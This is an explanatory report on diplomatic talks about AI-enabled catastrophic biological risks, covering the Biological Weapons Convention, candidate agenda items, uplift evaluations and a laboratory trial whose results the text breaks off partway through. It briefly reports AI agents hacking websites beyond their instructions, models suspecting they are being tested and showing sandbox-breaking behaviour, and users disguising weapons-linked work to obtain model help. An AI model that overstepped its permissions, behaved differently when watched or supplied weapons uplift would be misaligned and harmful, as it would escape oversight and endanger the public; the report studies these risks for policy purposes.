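# Diplomatic talks on catastrophic biological risks from advanced AI

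## What the talks are about and what rules already exist

In diplomatic talks on catastrophic biological risks from advanced AI, governments, together with scientists and companies, discuss how AI might help someone cause a biological disaster and what countries could agree to do to prevent it. The talks combine two fields of diplomacy that developed separately. Biological arms control is half a century old and is based on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972, while diplomacy about AI is only a few years old and has no treaty of comparable reach.

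Officials in both fields now raise the same concern. In August 2026 Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, who chairs the BWC negotiations in Geneva, opened a session by citing recent reports of AI being used to design viruses unknown in nature, according to analyst Richard Guthrie's daily reports for CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). A month later the United States and China agreed to open a dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it could cover the spread of biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors (groups and individuals not acting for a government), according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

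### What makes a biological event catastrophic

A catastrophic biological risk is the possibility of an event that kills or disables people on a very large scale, spreads across borders, and outpaces the vaccines, treatments and public health measures that might stop it. These features reinforce one another. A contagious disease that reaches many countries will reach some with few hospitals and laboratories, and while it circulates there it can return to countries that had brought it under control. Most outbreaks and most attempted biological attacks stay limited. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, but the harm was confined to people exposed to the letters because anthrax rarely passes from one person to another.

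The cause of a biological catastrophe may be natural, accidental or deliberate. In *Secretary-General Calls for Political Resolve to Strengthen Biosecurity, Ensure Science Advances Peace*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres used COVID-19 as an example of what a pathogen can do in peacetime, and warned that advances in technology make both accidents and deliberate misuse more likely. Biological weapons can also be used against livestock and crops, with severe economic effects. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, Khotcholava (2026) argues that measures to strengthen the BWC must cover agriculture and materiel as well as the risks that AI brings.

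An epidemic of this kind is a matter for diplomacy because no country can protect itself alone. A government may supervise its own laboratories and AI companies closely and still face a disease that began in a place with looser rules. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) makes a similar point about terrorism: the more states join the treaty, the fewer places remain where terrorists can work with impunity. Rivals also have a selfish reason to cooperate, since a contagious weapon could spread back to the attacker's own population. The Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* (2026) calls such weapons unpredictable and indiscriminate. An outbreak of unknown origin during a political crisis could also look like an attack, so governments would need a way to question each other and believe the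 answers.

### Two kinds of AI system

Two kinds of AI system come up in the talks. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, has held a separate briefing on each for people who follow the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC).

A general-purpose model is an AI system, such as a chatbot or an agent, trained for many tasks, including biology. UNIDIR's *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026) describes such systems as beginning to reshape how scientists conduct biological research. With a search engine, users have to know what to look for, judge which documents are right and piece the information together. A general-purpose model instead takes a question in ordinary language, explains the answer at the user's level and responds to follow-up questions. An agent can also carry out a chain of tasks on a computer with little supervision. The worry is that more people could attempt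 work that once needed a trained team. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better a person performs a task with AI than with the other resources available, such as the internet.

Developers train a biological AI model on biological data instead, such as protein or genome sequences, so that it can predict or design biological material. UNIDIR's *How can the Biological Weapons Convention address the dual-use challenges* (2025) dealt with these tools for molecular design and biological engineering. Older biology software mostly searched and compared. A scientist entered a sequence, and the program found its known relatives. A biological AI model can propose a sequence that has no close relative in nature. Researchers want this ability for vaccines and medicines, but the fear is that a skilled group could use it to design an agent worse than any found in nature, or one that doctors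 cannot treat. Meyer mentioned the security problem and the medical promise in the same sentence of his August remarks, and these models are hard to regulate largely because both are real.

The division between the two kinds of system is useful, but they can be used together. An agent built on a general-purpose model can operate a biological AI model for someone who could not have used it unaided, which would give the wider pool of users access to the more powerful designs. Neither kind of system produces a pathogen by itself. Somebody still has to turn advice or a design into living material, and governments and companies can intervene at that step, for example through synthesis screening, in which a supplier checks orders for custom DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, before making and shipping the material.

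### The Biological Weapons Convention

The BWC opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. It was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, and it has only 15 articles. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), lists 189 states parties, the countries bound by the treaty. Kiribati became the 189th in May 2025. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives the same figure, while *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives 190. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council belong. As of September 2025, Egypt, Somalia and Syria had signed but not ratified the treaty, and Israel and Djibouti had done neither.

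In Article I, the central promise of the BWC, states parties undertake never, in any circumstances, to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. The article does not mention use, which the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already prohibited. UNODA nevertheless describes the BWC as effectively prohibiting use, because nobody can use a weapon without first making or obtaining it.

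Four other articles matter most for the talks on AI.

- **Article IV (national implementation).** Each state party must take whatever measures are necessary to prohibit and prevent biological weapons on its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. The treaty leaves the content of these measures to each government.
- **Article V (consultation).** States parties undertake to consult one another, in pairs or as a group, and to cooperate in solving problems that arise under the treaty.
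- **Article VI (complaint).** A state party that suspects a breach may ask the Security Council to investigate, and all states parties must cooperate with an investigation that the Council starts. The Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* points out that China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto an investigation, and that the Council has never used this power.
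- **Article X (peaceful cooperation).** States parties undertake to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, and have a right to take part in it.

For many developing countries, Article X is a large part of what the treaty offers. Proposals to restrict access to biological AI models will meet the objection that they withhold peaceful science from the countries that have the least of it, and those countries can cite their rights under Article X.

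The institutions behind these promises are small. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an international organisation with its own inspectors to implement it. The BWC has the Implementation Support Unit, part of the UN disarmament office in Geneva. States parties created the unit in 2006, fund it entirely, and decided in 2022 to enlarge it from three staff members to four. It prepares meetings, helps countries join and carry out the treaty, and collects the reports that states parties exchange each year to reduce suspicion. These reports cover laboratories and biodefence programmes, disease outbreaks, legislation, past weapons programmes, vaccine plants and the publication of research. None of these categories covers AI models. In September 2025, the unit put record participation at 113 states parties, about three in five, and no inspectors visit countries to verify the reports. Governments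 spent years negotiating a protocol to strengthen the treaty, but the effort collapsed in 2001.

### Why the treaty already covers a weapon made with AI

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans states from holding biological agents and toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", in types and quantities that have no justification for preventing disease, for protection or for other peaceful purposes. It also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. The article doesn't list specific germs or techniques. Whether it bans a material depends on what the material is for, so the same rule applies to a virus found in an animal, one altered in a laboratory and one whose genome was generated by an AI model. States parties have affirmed at successive review conferences that the article covers new scientific developments.

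Article I of the BWC permits a government laboratory to use a biological AI model to design a virus that carries a gene therapy into a patient's cells, because the work has a peaceful justification. If the same laboratory uses the same model to design a virus for use against an enemy, it is developing a biological weapon and the state is in breach, regardless of how much of the design work the model did. The treaty bans a weapon that could kill a handful of people as firmly as one that could kill millions, so the word "catastrophic" helps set priorities in the talks but has no legal force under the treaty.

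An AI model is neither a germ nor a toxin. Under the purpose test, a model that a company has built for general use or for medicine is also hard to describe as equipment designed for hostile purposes, even if it could give dangerous help to someone who asked. So although Article I forbids a state to misuse such a model for weapons, it does not forbid anyone to build, sell or publish it.

### What the treaty leaves open

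The most obvious gap in the existing rules concerns AI developers. The BWC binds states, so it reaches companies only through the laws that governments pass under Article IV. The article gives no guidance on whether those laws should require a developer to test a model for dangerous biological capabilities, report the results or withhold the model. One state party might require all three while another relies on a general criminal ban on making biological weapons, and both could claim in good faith to have met their duty. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download its trained parameters and the developer can no longer control how people use it. A release that is lawful in one country therefore makes the model available to users in all the others.

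Treaties also don't bind non-state actors such as terrorist groups, whose members can be punished only under national law. Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, partly addresses this by requiring all states, including those outside the BWC, to keep weapons of mass destruction from such groups. SIPRI places the resolution within a wider set of rules that also includes the Australia Group, whose members coordinate their export controls, and a mechanism through which the UN Secretary-General can investigate the alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. These measures help, but they depend on governments with working police forces, customs services and laboratory oversight, and the Secretary-General can investigate only after an alleged attack.

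Lentzos (2025) noted in *Statement on Biological Weapons*, which a student delivered to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, that after half a century the BWC still lacks a formal mechanism for verifying that states comply. AI makes older proposals for such a mechanism look dated. In *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025), the International Science Council judges that lists of pathogens and inspections of facilities are increasingly inadequate. A list cannot name an organism that nobody has designed yet, and an inspector who walks through a laboratory may learn little about design work done on computers elsewhere.

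The BWC still has value. Guthrie, in CBW Events, grants that the treaty lacks institutions and verification, but gives it a major share of the credit for the fact that biological weapons did not become widespread over the past half-century, as many commentators had feared they would. This is a fair defence of the ban, but during those decades a biological weapon required scarce expertise as well as bad intentions, and AI might make that expertise easier to obtain.

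### Official and unofficial dialogue

Governments and experts discuss these gaps in two settings. Official dialogue, which diplomats call track 1, takes place between government representatives, who speak on instructions from their governments and can make agreements that commit their states. Unofficial dialogue, or track 2, takes place between experts who do not speak for their governments, such as academics, retired officials and company scientists. Nothing they say binds anyone, so they can try out an idea that no delegation is ready to propose, or admit that a policy their own country favours works badly. For the same reason, governments may ignore the results of these talks.

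BWC delegates do much of their bargaining informally, in small groups behind closed doors, but they still represent their governments there, so these talks are not unofficial. A clearer example of unofficial work is a 2024 exercise in Trieste, described in a report by the InterAcademy Partnership (2024), a network of national science academies. Participants simulated a scientific advisory body for the BWC, with AI as their test question. They endorsed the report informally and did not try to make recommendations. Some meetings combine official and unofficial work. UNIDIR (2026) and the Implementation Support Unit held two discussions for a range of stakeholders alongside the BWC negotiations in August 2026, partly on how a permanent advisory mechanism might work. Such help is useful to smaller delegations. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to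 Keep Up* (2026) notes that many of them have few people and little money, and that outside experts can explain technical developments in terms diplomats can act on.

In December 2026 the main official talks are in Geneva and between Washington and Beijing. The BWC Working Group, which states parties set up in 2022 to negotiate measures that strengthen the treaty, holds its tenth and last session in Geneva from 7 to 11 December. It decides by consensus, so any participating state can block a decision. The annual Meeting of States Parties follows from 14 to 16 December and is due to set the dates of the 2027 Review Conference. At a summit in September, the United States and China agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI and to plans for an AI incident channel, through which they would warn each other of serious incidents. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*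 listed bioweapons among the risks that concern both countries, ahead of a meeting between their presidents planned for 18 and 19 November. Unofficial expert meetings, including UNIDIR's briefings, give diplomats and scientists a place to talk between the formal sessions in Geneva.

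## Choosing which biological risks to discuss

Governments that agree to talk about AI and biology still have to decide which dangers to discuss. A meeting that tries to cover all of them will probably produce only general statements. The five main candidates are general-purpose models that help individuals and small groups, biological AI models that help experts design new agents, AI in state weapons programmes, AI agents that run laboratory work with little supervision, and accidents in legitimate research. They differ in who would cause the harm and in which part of the work AI changes.

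The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body of AI developers, describes two main fears, that AI could make harmful biological work easier for newcomers and that it could let experts cause greater harm. In either case, the work has planning and physical stages. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, uses this division for both deliberate attacks and laboratory accidents. AI has so far changed the planning far more than the physical work.

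### What experts and officials have named

The AIxBio Global Forum's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences*, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) published in July 2025, lists a broad range of risks. Its expert signatories warn that AI could lower barriers for malicious actors and raise the maximum possible harm. They also warn that AI could weaken defences such as disease surveillance and medical treatments, that AI agents could take research in unexpected directions, and that harmful organisms could escape by accident. They think AI-designed pathogens more dangerous than those in nature could become feasible within a few years if guardrails do not improve, though they call the timing uncertain.

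The statement's signatories include Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Weiwen Zhang of Tianjin University, George Church of Harvard and David Relman of Stanford, along with scientists from Nigeria and India and employees of Anthropic and the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience. They signed as individuals, so their agreement commits no government or company, but it shows that Chinese and American experts have already accepted one description of the problem. That description refers to "malicious actors" and accuses no state of running a weapons programme. The wording probably made the statement easier to sign, but it gives diplomats little help in discussing state weapons programmes, the most sensitive subject on their list.

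Officials have mostly talked about non-state actors. Bessent did so after the September summit. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, has warned that AI could increase the danger from biological weapons, particularly in the hands of non-state actors, according to Fakti.bg's *The New Danger*. The Chinese account of the summit quoted in The Straits Times refers to the risks and benefits of AI in general, so negotiators still have to decide how much of the dialogue will concern biology.

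### Individuals and small groups with general-purpose models

This risk comes from a person or small group with a motive but without professional laboratory training. A general-purpose model could help them plan, for example by finding mistakes. The Frontier Model Forum points out that such help does not require AI to advance biology, since the model only has to reduce the expertise a person needs to use existing knowledge.

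The physical stages remain hard even for a person with a good explanation, who still has to obtain material, work with it safely and reliably, and turn the result into something that can harm many people. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and scientifically trained members, tried to make biological weapons and is not known to have killed anyone with them. An AI model might have corrected some of the cult's errors, but it could not have done the laboratory work.

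Experts disagree about how far the risk has already grown. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) cites controlled trials of uplift and concludes that language models can now give meaningful technical guidance on engineering pathogens. Steph Guerra, lead author of an August 2026 report by the research organisation RAND, says in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that AI capabilities in biology are advancing very fast but that most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed. Both views can be right, because guidance can be useful to a student who is still far from being able to make a weapon.

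Rival governments have a strong common interest in preventing non-state actors from using AI to make biological weapons. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in The Standard's *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, argues that such a weapon could be catastrophic for both the United States and China. He also doubts that China would make strong commitments on AI safety and keep them. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) credit unofficial talks between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University with helping to produce a 2026 report on AI risks from non-state actors.

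Talks on biological risks can still turn into an argument about which country's models are less safe. MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models. A Chinese delegation could take this finding as an attack on its country's companies and reply that American models are also available to people who want to misuse them.

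### Experts who design agents that appear on no list

A biological AI model is most useful to somebody who already knows the field, so anyone misusing one would be a trained scientist, a well-funded group or a government laboratory. AI changes how biological agents are designed, and new agents would be missing from the pathogen lists behind many export controls and laboratory rules.

Signatories to the AIxBio Global Forum statement described models that could design single molecules and expected later models to design whole viral genomes. Soon afterwards, in September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported working viruses with AI-generated genomes, although these viruses infect only bacteria. Designing a virus that spreads among people and causes severe disease is much harder, because the virus has to do many things well inside a human body, and computers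 can't yet predict all of them. Someone must also build and test each design, and most designs fail. The signatories accept that this step is not trivial but say that the technical barriers keep falling.

The line between this item and the help chatbots give amateurs is becoming less clear. Axios reports that Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, a common early step in developing a drug. Anthropic does not make such research capabilities generally available in its most capable model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that the company's 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. The company therefore aimed its earlier safeguards mainly at novices who might try to recreate known weapons, but it now treats expert users as a concern too.

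Governments share an interest in preventing anyone from making new pathogens, but they also compete to own the medicines and industries that the same AI models make possible. Guerra worries less about drug companies' proprietary tools, which already restrict access, than about open tools and data from universities and research institutes. She proposes tiered access that would still let legitimate scientists use the most sensitive data. States would then have to agree on who counts as a legitimate scientist, and a researcher in a country under sanctions might not qualify even if a similar researcher in Boston would.

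### AI in state weapons programmes

A government that wanted biological weapons would already have trained staff, laboratories, money and the power to keep secrets, so advice that could greatly improve an amateur's chances would add little. AI could help it more by designing agents, analysing experimental results and speeding up an existing programme. Producing and delivering the weapon would still be difficult, as would controlling it after release.

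Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises the RAND report's finding that shortages of material or information might stop individuals, but well-resourced groups such as states might get past access controls. RAND proposes deterring states by raising the expected cost of an attack and reducing what the attacker could gain. Good hospitals and fast vaccine production can help deter a government by making an attack less likely to achieve its purpose.

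The public evidence is weak, and much of what governments know is presumably secret. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) reports that Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who once ran the relevant Pentagon programmes, said Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons. The accusation is serious, but all three countries are parties to the BWC, and the treaty has no inspectors who could check Weber's claim.

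Anthropic's findings are harder to interpret. It reported five cases in which people used its models for work that could support biological weapons. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes one grant application that presented its researchers as civilians, although Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute. Research of that kind can also lead to vaccines, and in another case the company judged that its model had given only limited help. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions, which protects its investigations but prevents other governments from learning who was involved.

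Rivals have a common interest in principle, since each would like the others to have no weapons programme. This is of limited use in a meeting, because no government will admit to a breach or reveal how it learned of someone else's. Even so, the talks can't leave out state programmes altogether. *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, from the INSS at the US National Defense University, argues that dangerous capabilities have spread well beyond the state programmes the treaties were written for, but accepts that those programmes have not disappeared.

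### AI agents that run or order laboratory work

An AI research agent might read the literature, choose software, design an experiment, send instructions to an automated laboratory and use the results to plan the next experiment. The person in charge might be a careful scientist, a careless one or somebody who intends harm. The agent could also take a dangerous step that nobody asked for, so talks about these agents have to cover mistakes by the system as well as misuse by its owner.

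Laboratory work is still only partly automated. Robots handle routine tasks better than unusual ones, laboratories need people for supplies and repairs, and a supplier or laboratory can refuse an order. But AI agents can already do some of the computer work. The Frontier Model Forum cites a RAND assessment in which agents could select and operate several biological AI models at a basic level. It also cites experimental work suggesting that safeguards inside a single piece of biological software are unlikely to be enough.

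The best evidence that AI agents exceed their instructions comes from computer security. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. These incidents did not involve biology, and breaking into a website is far easier for software than creating a pathogen. But they make it harder to dismiss the possibility that an agent with access to laboratory equipment would do something its operators had not approved.

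The United States and China have good reasons to discuss AI systems that do hazardous laboratory work without human supervision. Neither government wants such a system to start an outbreak, and they can discuss the risk without accusing each other of anything. There is also a precedent. In 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Requiring a qualified person to approve hazardous laboratory work would apply the same idea to biology, though the two governments would still have to decide which work counts as hazardous.

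### Accidents and mirror life

In a laboratory accident, the people involved are legitimate researchers who intend no harm. AI could raise the risk by making experiments faster and more numerous, or by proposing organisms whose behaviour nobody can predict. It does not change the physical work of containment, which requires staff to follow procedures, maintain equipment and report infections. Even good laboratories sometimes fail at these things.

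Mirror life is the most extreme example. Many biological molecules can take a left-handed or a right-handed form, and all known life uses the same form for each main type. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that human, animal and plant immune systems might not recognise such an organism, and that natural predators might not control it. Nobody has made one, and the group thought it was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody try unless new evidence showed it to be safe.

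AI is a small part of the danger from mirror life. It might help researchers solve some of the remaining problems sooner, but a mirror organism would be just as dangerous if people designed it unaided. The case for including mirror life in talks on AI is mainly practical, because governments would give up little by agreeing not to create it. Mirror life has no military use that anyone could control, and no industry depends on it yet. The BWC offers limited help because its ban depends on purpose, and a scientist could pursue mirror life for peaceful reasons.

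Accidents in general are a more awkward subject because the United States and China still disagree about the origin of COVID-19. Chinese officials could see a proposal to discuss laboratory safety as an attempt to reopen that dispute. Talks would be more likely to succeed if they dealt with future standards rather than past outbreaks.

### When suspicion is the danger

In NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published on 24 September 2026, Nathan Paxton argues that a government might react to a weapon its rival does not have. He reasons that scientists use the same biological tools for medicine and weapons, so an outsider who sees a tool in use learns almost nothing about its purpose. He also draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who found that leaders act on their interpretation of ambiguous signals, generally assume the worst, and carry suspicion from one area of rivalry into another.

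Paxton applies this to AI. American politicians and executives say that the United States must stay ahead and keep China from sharing in the gains, while some of them also say that AI could end humanity. Chinese leaders might conclude that the United States wants that power for hostile ends, and might also revise their view of its intentions on biological weapons. If they responded with secret work of their own, American officials would take that as confirmation of their fears. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which steps one country takes for its defence look threatening to another and set off an arms race.

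The argument has some historical support. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after it joined the BWC. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme, later wrote that he had believed the United States was doing the same and changed his mind only after visiting American sites in 1991. This false belief helped people in the programme justify their work, though it was not the programme's only cause.

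Claims that go further than the public evidence are also easy to find. A commentary in War on the Rocks asserts that adversaries can now use computers to design biological agents that evade surveillance and defeat stockpiled treatments. This is hard to reconcile with Guerra's view that most dangerous thresholds remain uncrossed. Governments may also start to rely on AI to assess threats. Vogel warns in *AI and bio threat assessments* that missing, inaccurate or deliberately corrupted data could lead such systems to mischaracterise a threat.

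Paxton's argument is weakest where it moves from AI rivalry to biological weapons. He presents this link as a possibility and gives no evidence that Chinese leaders have changed their view of American intentions. They could fear an American lead in AI for many economic and military reasons unrelated to biological weapons. Paxton also notes that biological weapons are slow and unpredictable, which makes them a poor answer to a rival's AI. Some accusations are also insincere. Vogel observes that Russia has accused, without concrete evidence, the United States and its partners of weapons activities, and a better explanation of American laboratories would not persuade a government that already knew its claim was false.

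Talks should therefore cover suspicion between governments, but not in place of the other agenda items, because it has little bearing on terrorism or laboratory leaks. Paxton's title also contrasts perception with capability too sharply, since a real advance in AI would give leaders better grounds for fear. States could begin by explaining how they use AI in biodefence, the work most likely to look like weapons development to outsiders.

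### Comparing the candidates

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the evidence above. "Severity" means how harmful a bad but plausible outcome would be, regardless of how likely it is.

| Agenda item | Severity | Strength of public evidence | Shared interest | Ease of discussion without secrets | Available action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals and small groups using general-purpose models | High | Moderate: uplift trials and reports of attempted misuse | Strong | Fairly easy if test details stay private | Common safety tests; synthesis screening |
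| Experts using biological AI models | Very high | Limited: design is improving, but dangerous new agents remain unproven | Mixed, because of commercial rivalry | Moderate; particular designs are information hazards | Tiered access to the most sensitive data and models |
| State weapons programmes | Very high | Weak: mostly accusations | Mixed; each side wants restraint from the other | Very hard | Reaffirming the BWC ban; better defences |
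| AI agents in laboratories | Uncertain, possibly very high | Early: computer incidents and basic biology tests | Strong | Fairly easy | Human approval for hazardous work |
| Accidents, including mirror life | Low to extreme | Good for ordinary accidents, theoretical for mirror life | Strong, but COVID-19 complicates it | Easy for future rules, hard for past events | Safety standards; a pledge not to create mirror organisms |
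| False beliefs about a rival's weapons | High if they lead to an arms race | Some historical support, little current evidence | Strong in principle | Moderate | Explanations of biodefence work |

Misuse by individuals and small groups is a better place to start talks than state programmes. The danger is serious, the evidence is fairly good, and officials on both sides can discuss it without admitting anything. State programmes would rank near the top on severity alone, but they are the subject governments can say least about. The same talks could cover AI agents in laboratories, since many of the same companies build the models and would have to test them.

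Terrorism is easy for delegates to discuss because terrorists don't take part in the talks, but spending years on it can become a way to avoid discussing the governments with the most capable laboratories. An agenda could start with non-state actors and still set a date for discussing what states themselves do with AI and biology.

### What a simple calculation can and cannot settle

People who disagree about these priorities often disagree about a few numbers. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 people or groups in the world are capable of a catastrophic biological attack. Each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of trying in a given year, each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and each successful attack kills 10 million people. Multiplying these numbers gives a long-run average of 10,000 expected deaths a year, although a successful attack would happen only about once in a thousand years.

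The next table changes the inputs one or two at a time.

| Invented case | Capable actors | Yearly chance that each tries | Chance of success | Deaths per success | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 10 million | 10,000 |
| AI makes ten times as many actors capable | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 10 million | 100,000 |
| The 9,000 newcomers are less skilled | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10% for the original 1,000, 1% for newcomers | 10 million | 19,000 |
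| AI makes the experts' weapons ten times as deadly | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 100 million | 100,000 |

People who fear chatbots most have the second row in mind, and those who fear biological AI models most have the fourth. They get the same total for different reasons and would want different agreements. A sceptic might prefer the third row, arguing that AI can teach a newcomer the theory without making that person as competent as an expert. Everyone accepts the multiplication but disagrees about how many people AI makes capable, how many of them want to kill on this scale, and how often they would fail at the physical work. Tests of models can help with the first question, but the number for intent is close to guesswork because there is no record of attacks this large from which to estimate it.

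The calculation also treats each actor as independent, but the release of one open-weight model could help all of them in the same week, and one successful attack could inspire imitators. It counts only deaths from the disease, so it omits economic collapse, the war that might follow if a government blamed the wrong country, and the lives saved by medicines that AI helps to develop. It also fits only some items on the agenda. An accident involves no decision to attack, and a government's choice to build weapons depends on strategy, so it can't sensibly be treated as a small yearly chance spread across a thousand similar actors.

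### Natural disease, agriculture and access to medicine

The obvious objection for many countries is that these talks are about the wrong diseases. According to the World Health Organization, tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, over a hundred times the starting figure in the invented example. A health minister with too few clinics may reasonably ask why diplomats should spend time on an attack that has never happened.

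Diplomats can choose problems where an agreement between governments would add something, even if other problems cause more deaths. Fighting tuberculosis mostly takes money, medicines and health workers, which other institutions already exist to provide, whereas only governments can agree on common rules for AI companies that serve users across borders. Some measures, such as laboratories that can quickly identify an unfamiliar disease, are useful whether the disease came from an animal, an accident or an attack.

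This answer is less convincing when the proposal is to restrict access. *BWC Article X* (2025), a study of the treaty's promise of peaceful cooperation, notes that each state party still decides what that promise requires. The Working Group's mandate includes a mechanism for carrying it out, so developing countries will compare what they receive through that mechanism with what they would lose under new controls on biological AI models. Guerra accepts that restrictions could slow science. If wealthy countries keep the best models for their own researchers and offer others only warnings about misuse, the objection will be correct. A proposal for tiered access would need to give qualified scientists in poorer countries a realistic way to qualify for and use the models, including computing power and training.

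Khotcholava wants measures under the BWC to cover agriculture. A disease that destroyed a staple crop could cause hunger across a region without infecting anyone, and a safety test that covers only human pandemics would miss it. Delegates could address this without adding an agenda item by including crops and livestock in the tests, laboratory rules and incident reports they already plan to discuss.

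## Agreeing on the evidence and sharing it safely

The hypothetical calculation above depended on how many people AI makes capable of an attack and how often they would fail at the physical work, both of which researchers can partly measure. Most of the published measurements come from AI companies and from institutes in the United States and Britain, so other delegations have to decide whether to trust tests they did not run. They may also have to decide without seeing the full results, because a complete account of what a model got right could help somebody cause harm.

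### How researchers measure uplift

Measuring uplift properly requires comparing two groups of similar people who attempt the same task, one with AI and one without. Such studies take months, and developers often release new models before the results appear. Much of what governments read about AI and biology therefore comes from quicker tests that measure something related to uplift, and readers have to infer the uplift themselves.

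The quickest test is a set of questions, usually called a benchmark. Evaluators put the same questions to a model and to human specialists and compare the scores. One widely used benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test, asks for practical help with laboratory problems. In 2025 the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on it, as Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Evaluators can easily repeat a benchmark on every new model, so it is useful for tracking progress. A high score is harder to interpret, because the model may have met the questions in its training data. Once several models approach full marks, their scores no longer show which is more capable. A model that can answer a specialist's question may also be less able to help a beginner who doesn't know what to ask. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks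 and Real-World Risk*, introduces a preprint largely about the gap between what these tests measure and the actual danger.

In expert red-teaming, specialists work with a model for hours or days to find the most serious help it can give, and graders judge the results. This can reveal abilities that no question set covers. But few people take part, there is often no comparison group, and the result depends on the specialists' skill and the graders' strictness. Models have also become more likely to notice when they are being tested. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's newest models expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and the company says this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

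Controlled studies come closest to measuring uplift itself. Some take place entirely on computers, and a few put people in a laboratory. Evaluators also run safeguard tests, which measure whether a model's protections work. These are easy to confuse with tests of what the model can do.

| Method | What evaluators compare | What the result can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | A model's answers with those of specialists | Following progress between models | Covers knowledge, not practical work |
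| Expert red-teaming | Specialists' work with a model against graders' standards | Finding serious help that question sets miss | Few participants, often no comparison group |
| Computer-based uplift study | People with and without AI on written or coding tasks | Whether people can use what a model knows | No physical work |
| Laboratory trial | People with and without AI at the bench | Whether advice turns into practical results | Slow and costly, so it describes older models |
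| Safeguard test | Harmful requests with the responses they receive | Whether protections work in one setup | Gives no measure of the ability underneath |

NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) warns that none of these evaluations directly measures biological risk. To estimate risk from a score, an analyst also needs to know who might use the model, where, and whether its help would remove an obstacle that had been stopping them.

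### The largest laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI's effect on beginners in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to a group that could use only the internet.

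The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no training in the laboratory work. The AI group could choose among the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including two released during the trial. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so the classifiers can't explain a poor result. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them, and the researchers had registered their main outcome in advance so that they could not switch to a more favorable one later.

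That outcome was completing the three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did so, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter, but also with AI more than doubling it.

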